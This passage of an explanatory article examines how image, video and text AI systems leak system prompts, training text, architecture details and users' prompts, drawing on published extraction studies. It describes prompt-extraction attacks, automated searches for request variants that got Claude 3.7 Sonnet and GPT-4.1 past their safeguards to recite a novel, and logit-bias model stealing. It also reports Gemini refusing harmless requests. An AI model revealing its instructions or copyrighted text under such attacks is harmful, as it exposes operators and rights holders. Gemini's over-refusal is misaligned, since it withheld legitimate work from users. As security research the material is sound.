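# Information leakage from image, audio and video generators: instructions, training data and configuration

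## What a media generator consists of and what can leak from it

A media generator leaks information when the images, sound or video it produces reveal something that the operator or the user did not mean to disclose. The generator is the whole system that turns a request into a finished file, usually several models and filters in sequence, including the network that makes the picture. It can leak the operator's hidden instructions, a photograph from the training data, a detail of that network's design, or the words that a user typed.

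Text-only chatbots also leak information, but a media generator has more components between the request and the result, and it can leak in more forms. These include lettering in a picture, speech on a soundtrack, and patterns in the pixels too faint for anyone to see.

### One request from start to finish

Companies seldom publish the full chain of components that a commercial product uses to handle a request such as "a dog in the rain, with sound". OpenAI's safety documents and Google's developer pages each cover parts of it, and *LTX-2* (HaCohen, Brazowski and colleagues, 2026) describes an open audio-video model in detail, including its numerical settings.

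The user's request usually goes to a language model first. The operator puts a system prompt, a text that directs the model's behaviour, before the request. Together, these make up the context, which is all the input the model has when it produces an output. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes safety prompts and policy checks by language models that refuse some requests before image generation begins. Traces of this stage can appear in the wording of a refusal, or in features of the picture that the operator wanted but the user never mentioned.

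A prompt rewriter then expands or alters the request. It may be the same language model or a separate one. Google Cloud's *Turn off Veo on Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform's prompt rewriter* says that the rewriter for Google's Veo video models can add a description of the video, camera motions, transcription and sound effects. A request for a video of a dog may therefore gain a breed, a street and a slow camera movement. Google's image models also have a rewriter, and Google Cloud's *Use prompt rewriter* lists four versions of Imagen in which it runs by default. A rewriter can also remove details. According to OpenAI's *Sora System Card* (2024), a language model removed the names of public figures from requests to the company's first Sora video model and replaced branded objects with generic ones. A user who asks for a well-known brand and gets a generic product is seeing the effect of that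 rule.

A text encoder converts words into lists of numbers because the image or video network cannot work on words directly. LTX-2 uses Gemma 3, a Google language model with 12 billion parameters, as its encoder. HaCohen and colleagues draw on all of its layers because the early ones carry more information about how words sound and the later ones more about what they mean. The encoder in *JavisDiT++* (2026), another audio-video model, accepts up to 512 tokens (words or parts of words). Users could detect such a limit from outside the system. If the last sentences of a very long request never affect the result, the encoder may have cut them off.

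The generator proper comes next and produces the picture and sound in compressed form. The decoder then turns the compressed form into pixels or a waveform. LTX-2 has separate decoders for pictures and sound. Its audio decoder outputs a mel spectrogram, an image-like table of the energy in each frequency band at each moment. Another network, the vocoder, turns the table into a waveform with 24,000 samples per second. A waveform sampled at that rate can't contain frequencies above 12,000 hertz, so a sharp cutoff there reveals something about the system that made the soundtrack. Decoders also leave subtler marks in pictures and sound.

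Output filters inspect the result. OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) lists video frames, audio transcripts and written descriptions of the scene among the things that the video model's filters scan. Users can gradually infer a filter's rules from what it lets pass. The testers whom OpenAI hired to attack the first Sora made more than 15,000 generations, and OpenAI reports that over many attempts they could work out which words tended to trigger the safeguards.

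Finally, the system marks the output and packages it as a file. ChatGPT Images 2.5 adds SynthID, an invisible watermark from Google DeepMind, and a record of origin in C2PA, an industry-standard format. The operator adds both to disclose that a machine made the picture. The file can carry other metadata, sometimes including the prompt and the seed.

### Diffusion and autoregressive generation

Most systems use one of two methods for the generator stage. The methods differ in how much of the context is present while the image is being generated, and this difference matters for leakage.

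A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it step by step. Sharma, Navuluru and colleagues (2026), in *Joint and Cross-Modal Video-Audio Generation and Editing*, a survey of systems that handle picture and sound together, set out the standard form. Let z be the compressed version of a training clip. In training, the developers mix z with random noise ε:

z_u = √ᾱ_u · z + √(1 − ᾱ_u) · ε

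Here u is the step, and ᾱ_u is a number that shrinks from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as u rises, so almost nothing of the clip remains at the last steps. The network receives z_u, the step u and a condition c (the encoded request), and training adjusts it to minimise the squared difference between the true noise ε and its estimate. To generate a clip, the system starts with pure noise and subtracts the estimated noise over many steps. The seed is the number that fixes the starting noise. The same seed, request and settings should produce the same result.

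One of the settings that can leak is the guidance weight, which controls how strongly the request influences the result. LTX-2 makes one prediction with the text and another without it, then amplifies the difference by a chosen factor. It does the same with and without the other medium, so that sound and picture match. HaCohen and colleagues report factors of 3 for text and 3 for the other medium in the video half of the network, and 7 and 3 in the audio half.

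An autoregressive model works more like a chatbot. An encoder first cuts the image or sound into pieces and replaces each piece with the nearest entry in a fixed codebook, which gives a sequence of tokens s₁, s₂, s₃ and so on. The model then generates one token at a time, each conditioned on all the tokens before it, and the probability of the whole sequence is the product of these conditional probabilities.

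OpenAI changed methods in March 2025. Its earlier DALL·E was a diffusion model, whereas OpenAI (2025) describes GPT-4o's image generation as an autoregressive model "natively embedded within ChatGPT". A system can also combine the two methods. A sample picture on the launch page, *Introducing 4o Image Generation* (2025), shows a whiteboard sketch in which tokens pass through a transformer (the type of network behind most language models) and then a diffusion stage to become pixels. The sketch is only part of a demonstration image, though many readers might mistake it for a specification of GPT-4o.

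Nearly all published systems that generate video and sound together use diffusion. Of the 29 methods that Sharma and colleagues compare, 28 generate audio as a continuous compressed signal, and none puts picture and sound into a single sequence of tokens. Commercial systems may differ. The survey leaves two of its five design categories blank for Alibaba's Wan 2.5 because the company has not disclosed the design.

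A separate diffusion model receives only the text that earlier stages pass to it, so it can't copy the system prompt into an image unless the language model includes the prompt in that text. In a native design such as GPT-4o's, the network that produces the image tokens may have the system prompt in its own context, in which case the prompt can appear in the image without another component passing it on. Experiments are needed to measure how often this happens.

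### Four kinds of content

Under the definition above, an output leaks a secret if an observer can infer the secret from it, even if the output does not show the secret directly. Four kinds of content can leak.

| What leaks | How it could show in the clip of the dog | Where the system holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | A sentence from the operator's rules appears on a shop sign behind the dog | System prompt; the rewriter's own instructions |
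| Training data | The dog, the street and the framing match one real photograph | Weights of the generator |
| Architecture and settings | The soundtrack has no energy above 12,000 hertz | Decoder, vocoder, guidance weights, seed |
| The user's own prompt | A stranger who receives the clip finds the typed request in the file | Context, rewriter, file container |

The harmed party differs from row to row. Leaked instructions or settings expose the operator. A reproduced photograph exposes the photographer or the person in it, who may never have used the system. A leaked prompt exposes the user, and the operator may have caused the leak by deliberately writing the prompt into the file as a convenience.

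### What the observer can reach

Evidence of a leak is hard to interpret without knowing what the observer had access to. Someone who has only the finished file can read its metadata, look for watermarks, measure regularities in the pixels or the waveform, and read any words in the picture. They cannot repeat the generation, and they often do not know what the user asked for. If the picture shows a line of text on a wall, they may therefore be unable to tell whether it came from the operator's instructions or the user's request.

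Black-box access is the ability to send requests and see outputs, with no view of the weights or internal values. Most experiments on commercial systems depend on it, because it allows observers to compare outputs. Google's interface for Veo 2 makes comparison unusually easy, because a developer can fix the seed, ask for up to four videos at once, and switch the rewriter off. If the dog walks and the camera moves slowly when the rewriter is on, but both are still when it is off, and everything else is equal, then the rewriter is the likely source of the movement. Many consumer products offer no such switches, so an observer has to rely on repetition. A phrase that returns in the same form across many unrelated requests probably has a fixed source.

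Someone who has the weights can run the model without filters, record its internal values and test how well it predicts a given photograph. LTX-2's developers released all its weights and code, so its architecture is public and the training data is the main thing left to extract. Weights are less useful for recovering instructions, because a system prompt is text that the operator supplies when the product runs, and a copy of the image model would normally not contain it.

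### Three things that resemble leakage

Some apparent leaks are published information, such as Google's description of its rewriter and the guidance weights of LTX-2. Whether a rewritten prompt counts as a leak can depend on the length of the original. Google Cloud states that the interface returns the rewritten prompt only if the original has fewer than 30 words, so a developer who submits "A dog in the rain, with sound" receives the expanded text. Google would withhold the expanded text of a 40-word prompt, and anyone who reconstructed it from the video would have found a leak. Published information is also not always exact. HaCohen and colleagues give the video and audio halves of their network 14 and 5 billion parameters in the description of the method, but 13 and 3 billion in the conclusion.

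Journalists and researchers also make informed guesses, which can come to be taken as fact when others repeat them. When GPT-4o's image generator appeared, heise online reported in *Image generator from GPT-4o* that OpenAI had said the model was autoregressive. It also described the likely design, but warned that this description was based on assumptions and observations.

Plausible invention is harder to rule out, because a model can write a convincing system prompt without having one in its context. Current image models also render long passages of text well enough for the result to look like a document. In its tests of ChatGPT Images 2.5, OpenAI instructed the models to draw a picture that contained both a "visible reasoning scratchpad" and a final answer, and graded only the answer. The models drew the scratchpad because they were told to, and the test did not measure whether the drawn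 reasoning matched anything that the network computed. Someone who saw such a picture without the instruction might believe that the system had exposed its private reasoning.

The third case is also called leakage. In image generation, semantic leakage means that words the user wanted only as lettering also change the rest of the scene. *When Scene Text Hijacks the Scene* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured this in four open models and two commercial ones, GPT-Image-2 and Google's Nano-Banana-2. A typical request described a bus station with a large sign reading "A brown leather suitcase by the door". If the system treats the words purely as lettering, no suitcase should appear in the station.

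To test for this, the researchers wrote 60 goals, each a visible condition mentioned in the lettering but not in the scene description. They phrased each goal in three ways and placed each phrasing in two scenes, which made 360 pictures per model. Software then masked the lettering so that the judge, a model that answers questions about images, could not read it. The judge scored whether the condition held in the rest of the picture, and a score above 0.5 counted as leakage. When compared with human labels, 97.4% of the judge's positive verdicts were correct, and it found 82.1% of the true cases.

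The share of goals that leaked ranged from 71.7% for LongCat, an open model, to 98.3% for each of the two commercial systems. These figures count a goal as leaked if any of its six pictures passed the threshold, so they overstate how often a single request would leak it. The average score over all six pictures was 0.38 for LongCat and 0.73 for GPT-Image-2. In a control that kept the scene but changed the lettering, none of the comparison pictures passed the threshold, so the scenes alone did not produce the suitcases. The commercial systems also reproduced more than 92% of the requested words, so spelling failures do not explain the result either.

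None of this discloses a secret, because the user supplied the words. It is relevant to leakage because these models do not firmly separate text to draw from text to follow as instructions, so text meant as one can be treated as the other. Li and colleagues document lettering that acts as an instruction. An instruction that appears as lettering would be the same confusion in reverse, although their experiment did not test for it.

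### Which component leaked

When a media generator leaks information, the component that held the information may not be the one that released it. Suppose the words "slow tracking shot, wet asphalt" appear in the sky of a generated video, though the user never typed them. The prompt rewriter probably wrote the words, the video generator drew them, and the output filters did not catch them. The operator's system prompt may have played no part, in which case a report that the product had "leaked its system prompt" would be wrong.

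Which component leaked the information also determines which remedy could work. A stricter system prompt will not remove a photograph stored in the generator's weights, and retraining the generator will not remove a request written into the file's metadata. Often the output does not show which component was responsible. When OpenAI tested ChatGPT Images 2.5 with requests designed to break its rules, a larger share ended in a harmless picture than in a result blocked by the safeguards (77.0% against 21.9% for one of the two models). A user who receives a harmless picture cannot tell from it whether a rewriter softened the request or the image model had learned to avoid the subject.

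An observer who correctly identifies a component may still not be able to tell which product it came from. *JavisDiT++* takes its video decoder from Wan2.1, an earlier open model from Alibaba, and its audio decoder from AudioLDM2. *JoVA* (2025), another audio-video system, also uses the Wan2.1 video decoder. A mark that this decoder leaves in the pixels would therefore be consistent with Wan2.1, *JavisDiT++* and *JoVA*.

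## How text-only language models leak

A text-only chatbot has far fewer components than a media generator, often just a language model and an output filter. The system prompt can leak from the model's context, and passages of training text from its weights. Details of the network's design can leak through the numbers that some interfaces return with each answer.

### Instructions

A language model can repeat its system prompt because the prompt is part of the text from which it predicts the next word. The system prompt, the user's messages and the model's earlier answers reach the network as one sequence of tokens. Labels mark where the system prompt ends and the user's message begins, but *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini, 2026) describes these labels as conventions, not as a separation built into the architecture. Models also copy from the context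 in ordinary tasks, such as correcting one sentence of a letter and returning the rest unchanged.

A model therefore has to learn that the system prompt is an exception. Developers train models to follow an instruction hierarchy, in which the operator's instructions outrank the user's. *Large-Scale RL Improves Instruction Hierarchy on Frontier LLMs* (2026) lists system prompt extraction among the problems this training should address, and credits Perez and Ribeiro (2022) with describing it. According to the survey *Data Security in Large Language Models* (2025), Perez and Ribeiro defined prompt leakage as replacing the prompt's original goal with the goal of printing part or all of the prompt.

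Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito (2023), in *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models*, turned this into a measurement. They gave 11 models secret prompts from three collections and sent each model a fixed set of requests: five that they had written by hand and 100 paraphrases by GPT-4. (For GPT-4 itself they used only the 15 most effective, to save money.) A trained classifier then chose the most credible of the resulting texts as the final guess, without seeing the true prompt. The researchers did have the true prompt, and scored the guess against it in two ways. An exact match required every sentence of the prompt to appear word for word in the guess. The approximate match used a ratio:

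length of the longest common subsequence of prompt and guess ÷ length of the prompt ≥ 0.9

The longest common subsequence is the longest series of tokens that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. If a prompt has 200 tokens and the guess contains 185 of them in the right order, the ratio is 0.925 and the guess counts. One altered word could still make it fail the exact test.

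Averaged over the three collections, the share of approximate matches ranged from 67.9% for Alpaca-7B, a small open model, to 95.2% for Llama-2-chat-70B. GPT-4 had 86.0% approximate and 63.3% exact matches. For Llama-2-chat-7B, on a collection of prompts similar to those of real services, 76.5% of the guesses matched approximately but only 14.4% exactly. Llama-2-chat, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 all mark the boundary between system prompt and user message, but this did not stop the prompts from leaking.

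Both of these scores compare wording, so a paraphrase or summary that reveals every rule can score low on them. Later studies therefore added scores for meaning. *PSM* (2025) counts a leak if the wording overlaps by more than 90% or if a judge model finds that the extracted text paraphrases the original. Scores for meaning, however, can rise when nothing specific has leaked. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) reports that, with a defence called AdvGuard, one set of prompts produced scores of 0.00 for exact matches, 0.01 for substring matches and 0.33 for semantic similarity. A refusal that mentions the subject of the conversation may produce some similarity.

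In *Just Ask*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) claim that their automated attacker succeeded against all 41 commercial models it tried. They counted an attack as successful if repeated attempts on a model gave similar answers, which measures agreement, not accuracy. They classified only 2% of the extracted texts as verbatim. Another 29% had detailed structure and specific rules, and 68% contained little more than the model's identity and general guidelines about being helpful, honest and harmless. A text of the last kind would resemble many system prompts. Zheng and colleagues did better on the few systems whose prompts they could check. Their text for xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast had a similarity of 0.89 with the prompt that xAI had published.

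To avoid the problem of near matches, Serpa and colleagues put a random string of 16 letters and digits in a system prompt, with an order never to reveal it. An AI agent, steered by a human researcher, then tried to obtain the string, and only an exact match counted. There are about 5 × 10²⁸ such strings, so a model could not have produced the right one by inventing a plausible answer. The researchers targeted 363 models listed on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models. Seventeen could not be tested, for instance because they were no longer available. The agent obtained the string from 296 of the other 346 (86%) and failed with 50.

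The agent kept retrying the models that had not yet leaked, and one success was enough to count a model as leaking. The 86% is therefore the share of models that leaked at least once over repeated attempts, not the chance that a single request would work. The string was also meaningless, and a model might be less likely to reveal a credit card number. Because the test looked for an exact match, it would miss a secret that was encoded or only partly revealed.

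Other researchers have tested products in use. Ogundoyin and colleagues (2025), cited by Serpa and colleagues, reported that 92.2% of 14,904 custom GPTs (versions of ChatGPT that users set up for particular tasks) were vulnerable to system prompt extraction. In *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications*, Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested 200 applications on each of six platforms, including OpenAI's GPT Store and ByteDance's Coze. They concluded that 1,064 of the 1,200 leaked their prompts, with rates from 81.0% to 93.5% per platform. Because the prompts were not public, the researchers relied on the developer's confirmation or, failing that, on an answer that stayed the same in at least seven of ten repetitions and that two reviewers accepted. Every leaked prompt revealed how the application worked, and 1.6% contained access secrets such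 as API keys, which let whoever holds them use a paid service at the developer's expense.

### Protective instructions

Operators disagree about whether a system prompt should be secret, but many add a sentence to it that forbids disclosure. About 52% of the leaking applications in the study by Yang and colleagues had such a sentence. This figure does not measure how much these sentences help, because nobody could read the prompts of the applications that did not leak.

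Experiments with known prompts are more informative, but their results differ. Zheng and colleagues tested four leading models and found that a simple "do not reveal" instruction lowered the average similarity between the extracted and true prompts only from 0.719 to 0.676. The similarity rose slightly for Claude Opus 4.5. A longer instruction that described the known types of attack lowered the average to 0.587. In *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings* (2026), by contrast, a simple protective instruction greatly weakened every attack tested, but according to the paper, none of those attacks had been designed to get past a defence. A protective instruction may therefore stop someone who tries a known request once, but do much less against someone who changes approach after each refusal.

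Yang and colleagues also looked inside three open models to see why such sentences fail. They measured attention, the set of weights that determines how much each earlier token contributes to the next one. For each attack they computed

A_def ÷ (A_def + A_adv)

where A_def is the average attention that the answer pays to the protective instruction and A_adv the average attention it pays to the attacker's request. The ratio tended to be lower in successful attacks than in failed ones, and the difference was already present at the first token of the answer. It arose late in the calculation. The network first gives each earlier token a raw score for its relevance to the word it is about to write, and the attacker's request, being the thing the model is answering, scored slightly higher. A function called softmax then converts raw scores to weights exponentially, which turned the small advantage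 into a large one.

This explains why a protective sentence loses its influence, but not how the copying works. The evidence is also mainly correlational, and it comes from models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, which are much smaller than most commercial ones. A defence that the same researchers built on this finding gives some support for a causal reading. They trained a short series of numerical vectors, placed after the protective sentence, to draw the model's attention back to it, and leakage fell to about the level achieved with the best existing defences.

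Those existing defences reduced the quality of ordinary answers. One, SysVec, replaces the written prompt with learned vectors, which leaves no text to copy. It scored between 1.08 and 1.95 on a ten-point scale of leaked information, compared with 5.25 to 7.09 for four methods that add or rearrange written text. But its ordinary answers scored about 4 out of 10 for quality, compared with 6.0 to 7.6 for the written methods. Yang and colleagues report that their method improved usability by more than 33% over SysVec and a similar defence.

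### Training text

An operator can delete a system prompt, but training text is stored in the model's weights, and the model can reproduce it for a user who supplies only a few words. Extraction is verbatim when the output repeats a passage of the training data word for word. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper et al., 2026) describes the standard test. A researcher gives the model the first 50 tokens of a 100-token passage from the training data and counts a success if the model continues with exactly the other 50 (about 38 words).

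The result depends on how the system chooses each token. If it always takes the most probable one, the test gives the same result for a passage every time. Most products instead draw tokens at random according to their probabilities. For this case, *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) describes a version of the test that multiplies the probabilities of the 50 correct tokens to get the probability of the whole passage, and counts a success if that reaches a chosen threshold. If the model gives every correct token a probability of 0.99, the passage has a probability of 0.61. At 0.90 per token, it is 0.005. Over 1,000 tokens, even 0.99 per token gives a probability of about 0.00004, so a model that has memorised a long text very well will still usually get at least one token wrong.

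The standard test, which gives a model a passage to continue, seldom reveals memorised text in chatbots because they are trained to answer users instead. In 2023 Nasr and colleagues showed that this training does not remove the memorised text. As Ahmed and colleagues recount, a repetitive request unrelated to the recovered passages made ChatGPT 3.5 emit training data. Nasr and colleagues could not see OpenAI's training set, so they counted only exact matches of at least 50 tokens with a large collection of text that developers probably use for training. The longest match was slightly over 4,000 characters.

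In 2025, Cooper and colleagues extended this to whole books. They gave Llama 3.1 70B, a Meta model with public weights, only a short opening passage from *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and reproduced the entire book almost word for word. Access to the weights let them use beam search, which follows several possible continuations at once and keeps the most probable.

Ahmed and colleagues then tested commercial models between mid-August and mid-September 2025. They gave each model the opening words of a book and, if it continued roughly correctly, repeatedly asked it to go on. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied directly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 complied only after an automated search found a variation of the request that got past their safeguards.

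To score the result, the researchers looked for passages that the output and the book had in common. They joined passages separated by only a few differing words, discarded everything shorter than 100 matching words, and divided the number of words left by the length of the book. Their best runs for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* gave these results:

| Model | Variations tried to pass safeguards | Share of book recovered | Longest near-verbatim passage | Cost of the continuation requests |
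|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 0 | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |

The researchers tuned the settings separately for each model, so the table does not rank the models by risk. The book is also atypical. The researchers mostly chose titles that Llama was already known to have memorised, yet most of their experiments recovered 10% or less of the text. As a control, they tried a novel published on July 31, 2025, after all four models' training data ended. No model could continue its opening, which supports the view that the recovered text came from memory.

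The low figure for GPT-4.1 is partly due to refusals. The model stopped at the end of the first chapter. By starting afresh at each later chapter and retrying after refusals, the researchers could look for memorised text that the first procedure had never reached. Output filters also affected the results. Gemini's interface sometimes returned a notice about its rules against reciting copyrighted material instead of text, though changing the settings made this happen less often.

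GPT-4.1 produced characters and events from *A Game of Thrones* but no passage that met the 100-word rule, so it scored zero under a method that excludes retellings by design. It is hard to tell from a short passage whether a model is imitating a work or has stored its words, but coincidence is not a credible explanation for a long one. Researchers use membership inference to address the separate problem of whether a work was in the training data of a model that does not reproduce it.

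### The width of the network

A text model can also leak part of its design without describing it in text. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, recovered the hidden dimension of several OpenAI models. The hidden dimension, or width, is the number of values the network uses to represent its state just before it chooses a token. It tends to rise with the total number of parameters.

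The method relies on the last step of the calculation. The network has a hidden state g, a list of h numbers, and multiplies it by a fixed table of weights W to get one score, or logit, for each of the l tokens in the vocabulary:

z = W · g

The softmax function then turns the scores z into probabilities. The vocabulary is much larger than h, the size of the hidden state. GPT-4, for example, has a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, while h was typically a few thousand in models at the time. Each list of scores is therefore very long, but it is determined by only h independent numbers.

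Suppose that h is 2 and the vocabulary has three tokens. Each answer then gives three scores, which can be plotted as a point in space. The points from all requests lie on one plane, because the model computes each set of scores from only two hidden numbers. An observer who sees this plane can tell that h is 2 without seeing g or W.

For a real model, the researchers sent n random requests, with n larger than h, and put the lists of scores side by side in a matrix Q. Since Q = W · H, where H contains the n hidden states, Q can have at most h independent columns. A standard technique, singular value decomposition, gives one number for each independent direction in the matrix. The first h numbers are large, and the rest would be zero but are tiny because of rounding errors. The position of the sharp drop gives h. On Pythia-1.4B, an open model with a width of 2,048, the drop came at 2,047.

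Commercial interfaces did not return all the scores. OpenAI's gave the logarithms of the probabilities of the five most likely tokens, and it let the user add a bias to the score of any chosen token. That was enough. Let R be the token that the model would normally choose, and let i be another token, to which the user adds a bias B large enough to bring it into the top five. The interface then returns

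y_i = z_i + B − S and y_R = z_R − S

where S is the same unknown quantity in both, the term that makes the probabilities add up to one. Subtracting removes it:

z_i − z_R = y_i − y_R − B

Each query gives this difference for four tokens, and further queries with other tokens build up the list of scores. Scores for somewhat more than h tokens are enough to show the drop, so the list need not cover the full vocabulary.

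With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues applied this to five of its models. They found widths of 1,024 for ada, 2,048 for babbage and 1,536 for babbage-002, for one or two dollars each. Measuring two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo cost $200 and $800. OpenAI confirmed all five widths and asked the researchers not to publish the GPT-3.5 Turbo widths. For ada and babbage they also recovered the table W itself, for $4 and $12, up to an unknown linear transformation. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) explains a refinement from the same work that narrows this uncertainty. The network rescales its hidden states to lie on a sphere, so the scores lie on an ellipsoid, whose shape rules out most of the possible transformations. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to recover the layers before the last.

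The method measures the number of dimensions that reach the output, which can differ from the number in the design. For the smallest GPT-2, it gave 757 instead of 768 because 11 dimensions were effectively unused. An operator could also inflate the figure on purpose. Carlini and colleagues made the same GPT-2 appear to have 1,024 dimensions by adding extra weights and random noise to the last layer.

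OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces after the researchers informed them, to prevent the attack or make it more expensive. The paper proposes, among other measures, refusing requests that both use the bias and ask for probabilities, since the combination makes the attack about ten times cheaper. Removing the probabilities alone would not be enough, because the researchers could still recover the scores by finding how much bias each token needed before the model chose it.

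### Why text leakage is easy to measure

Researchers can measure many of these leaks exactly because the source and the output are both text. A program can directly compare a system prompt with a model's answer, or a book with the model's version of it. If a video generator speaks a line of its instructions, someone must first transcribe the speech, and a transcription error can look like an error in the leak.

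Researchers can also check text for exact matches. A planted string either appears in the answer or does not, and 50 tokens in the right order are very unlikely to be a coincidence. An image model may reproduce a memorised photograph with every pixel slightly changed, so researchers have to decide how similar an output must be to count as a match. The same problem arises in text when a model paraphrases or translates, and researchers then use semantic scores and judge models, which give less certain results.

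Finally, long outputs are cheap to obtain. Ahmed and colleagues spent $2.44 on the continuation requests that extracted three quarters of a novel from Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Zhang and colleagues could run their full set of requests against a GPT-4 prompt for less than a dollar. At these prices, researchers can repeat an attempt hundreds of times, test many models and include controls.

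## Hidden instructions that appear in generated images

Hidden text can get into a picture in two ways. Sometimes the operator's software adds words to the user's request, and the image model draws them as lettering because it can't distinguish them from the user's own words. In other cases, the user asks for a picture of the instructions in a language model's context. Added words tend to be short descriptions such as "female", so they show how a rule changed one request, while a picture of the instructions can show the rule's wording.

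### Words added to a request

In July 2022, OpenAI announced a technique to make its image model show a wider range of people, in *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2*. OpenAI applied it "at the system level" to requests that described a person without giving race or gender, such as "firefighter". In the company's internal tests, users were 12 times more likely to say that the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds with the technique than without it. The announcement did not explain how the technique worked, and users who saw only the pictures could have assumed that OpenAI had retrained the model.

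*A Sign That Spells* (Offert and Phan, 2022) describes a test that Andy Baio posted on Twitter. He asked DALL-E 2 for a sign but ended the request before saying what the sign should read. DALL-E 2 returned pictures of people holding signs with words such as "woman", "Africa", "black" and "Asian". Baio concluded that OpenAI was adding such words to some requests. New Scientist's *AI art tool DALL-E 2 adds 'black' or 'female'* (2022) reports that Richard Zhang of Adobe Research tried three similar requests and got pictures containing the words "BLACK", "FEMALE" and "BLACK MALE".

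The added word became visible because the request was unfinished. The image model receives a single string of text, with nothing to mark where the user's words stop, so if software appends "black" to "a person holding a sign that says", the prompt describes a sign with the word "black" on it. If the request is "a portrait of a firefighter", the same added word describes the person and does not appear as lettering. In Zhang's first picture, the word may have affected both the sign and the person, since a Black woman held the sign.

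DALL-E 2 was also bad at spelling. Offert and Phan note that it often put a word's letters in the wrong order. Jamie Simon, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told New Scientist that generated images rarely contained coherent text unless the text was in the prompt. Several correctly spelled demographic words were therefore hard to attribute to chance.

An OpenAI spokesperson then confirmed the explanation, telling New Scientist that the company modified "underspecified" prompts by adding a race and gender, with weights based on the world's population. No one could have learned that much from the signs alone, because each one shows at most one addition. Someone who collected 100 signs and found an added word on 30 could estimate that the software altered 30% of such requests, give or take 9 percentage points. This estimate would be too low if the model sometimes failed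 to draw the word.

DALL-E 3, which followed in October 2023, had a prompt rewriter. According to OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), GPT-4 wrote the prompts that ChatGPT sent to the image model, adding details about people when the user's request lacked them. OpenAI also tried passing the prompts through a second language model, which raised the score for following the company's guidelines from 64.0 to 75.3 or 77.1, depending on the model. Partly to avoid delays, OpenAI launched without this step and relied on ChatGPT's system prompt alone.

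The rule therefore existed as text in ChatGPT's context, where users could access it directly. The Decoder's *DALL-E 3's system prompt reveals OpenAI's rules for generative image AI* reports that ChatGPT disclosed the instructions on request, with the same wording for different accounts. The instructions included a rule to specify gender and race, especially in pictures of professions.

A rewriter that composes a whole new description could complete the sentence about the sign, which should make stray lettering less likely, but some still appeared. Know Your Meme's *Ethnically Ambiguous AI Prompt Injection*, a user-edited page, records pictures from DALL-E 3 and Microsoft's Bing Image Creator that contained the words "ethnically ambiguous". The earliest date from October 2, 2023. One came from a request for security-camera footage of the rapper Drake and a bear. In November, a user who had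 asked for Homer Simpson surrounded by swords posted a picture with the words "Ethinically Ambigaus".

Some of the requests on the page left room for text, for example by asking for a cartoon with a caption but not specifying the wording. The requests for Drake and Homer Simpson did not. Perhaps the phrase appeared as lettering because it is hard to draw any other way, although nobody seems to have tested this.

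The evidence for the phrase "ethnically ambiguous" is weaker than for the DALL-E 2 signs. OpenAI's system card confirms that ChatGPT added demographic details but does not mention the phrase, and Know Your Meme lists its entry as still under evaluation. But several users posted unrelated pictures containing the same unusual phrase, sometimes misspelled, which suggests a common source. For the Bing pictures, that source could have been a Microsoft component.

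### When the picture contains no lettering

Most words added to a prompt change what the picture shows without appearing in it as text. OpenAI's system card gives an example from an early version of DALL-E 3, where the subject was a kingdom of tiny potato kings. The rewritten prompt added a middle-aged Filipino man and a young white woman with freckles, and both became part of the scene.

Words added to a prompt are much harder to infer from the people in a picture than from a sign. In *Rendering misrepresentation*, Baum and Villasenor (2024) compared DALL-E 3's pictures with its rewritten prompts, which they could read. When they asked for "a group of rich people", the rewriter added the word "diverse", but slightly fewer than half of 20 pictures showed a group with some diversity. When they asked for "rich people", the rewritten prompt did not mention diversity. All 20 pictures they requested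 of "a successful person" appeared to show a young white man. None of the rewritten prompts for those pictures gave an age, gender or ethnicity, so the image model must have supplied those features.

In other cases the rewriter contributes to a stereotype. *Text-to-Image Models and Their Representation of People from Different Nationalities* (2025) examined DALL-E 3's rewritten prompts for people from many countries and found that, for some activities, they often contained the word "traditional". It concludes that rewriting may have introduced some of the cultural elements in the pictures. Someone with only the pictures could not separate this effect from the image model's own tendencies.

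Google's problems with Gemini in February 2024 are harder to explain for the same reason. The chatbot produced racially diverse pictures of German soldiers from the Second World War, and Google stopped it from generating people. In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Raghavan (2024), a senior vice president at Google, wrote that the company had tuned the feature to show a range of people but had not allowed for requests where a range was clearly wrong. Raghavan added that the model had also become too cautious and refused harmless requests.

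Raghavan did not say whether Gemini added words to prompts. "Tuned" could refer to further training or to a change in the instructions, and OpenAI's system card uses the same verb for edits to ChatGPT's system prompt. Platformer's *Google hits pause on Gemini's people pictures* described Gemini as rewriting requests to make them more diverse, and Tom's Guide's *Google made Gemini an 'over cautious' middle manager* reported that the chatbot altered requests before sending them to Imagen 2, the model that drew the pictures. An Ars Technica article in the AI Incident Database said more cautiously that Gemini "seems to" insert terms such as "South Asian" or "non-binary". It relied partly on a user who claimed to have persuaded Gemini to describe the process.

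According to Know Your Meme, Gemini also introduced some of its pictures with phrases such as "people with diverse backgrounds". Words added to the prompt are therefore the most likely explanation, but Google did not confirm this in its account, whereas OpenAI's spokesperson did for DALL-E 2.

### Instructions drawn as fridge magnets

In November 2025 Max Woolf, who writes about AI models and builds tools for them, tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, popularly known as Nano Banana. The model drew sensible text that he had not supplied, including newspaper copy and computer code. Woolf thought the model might be good with language, or a prompt rewriter might have supplied the words.

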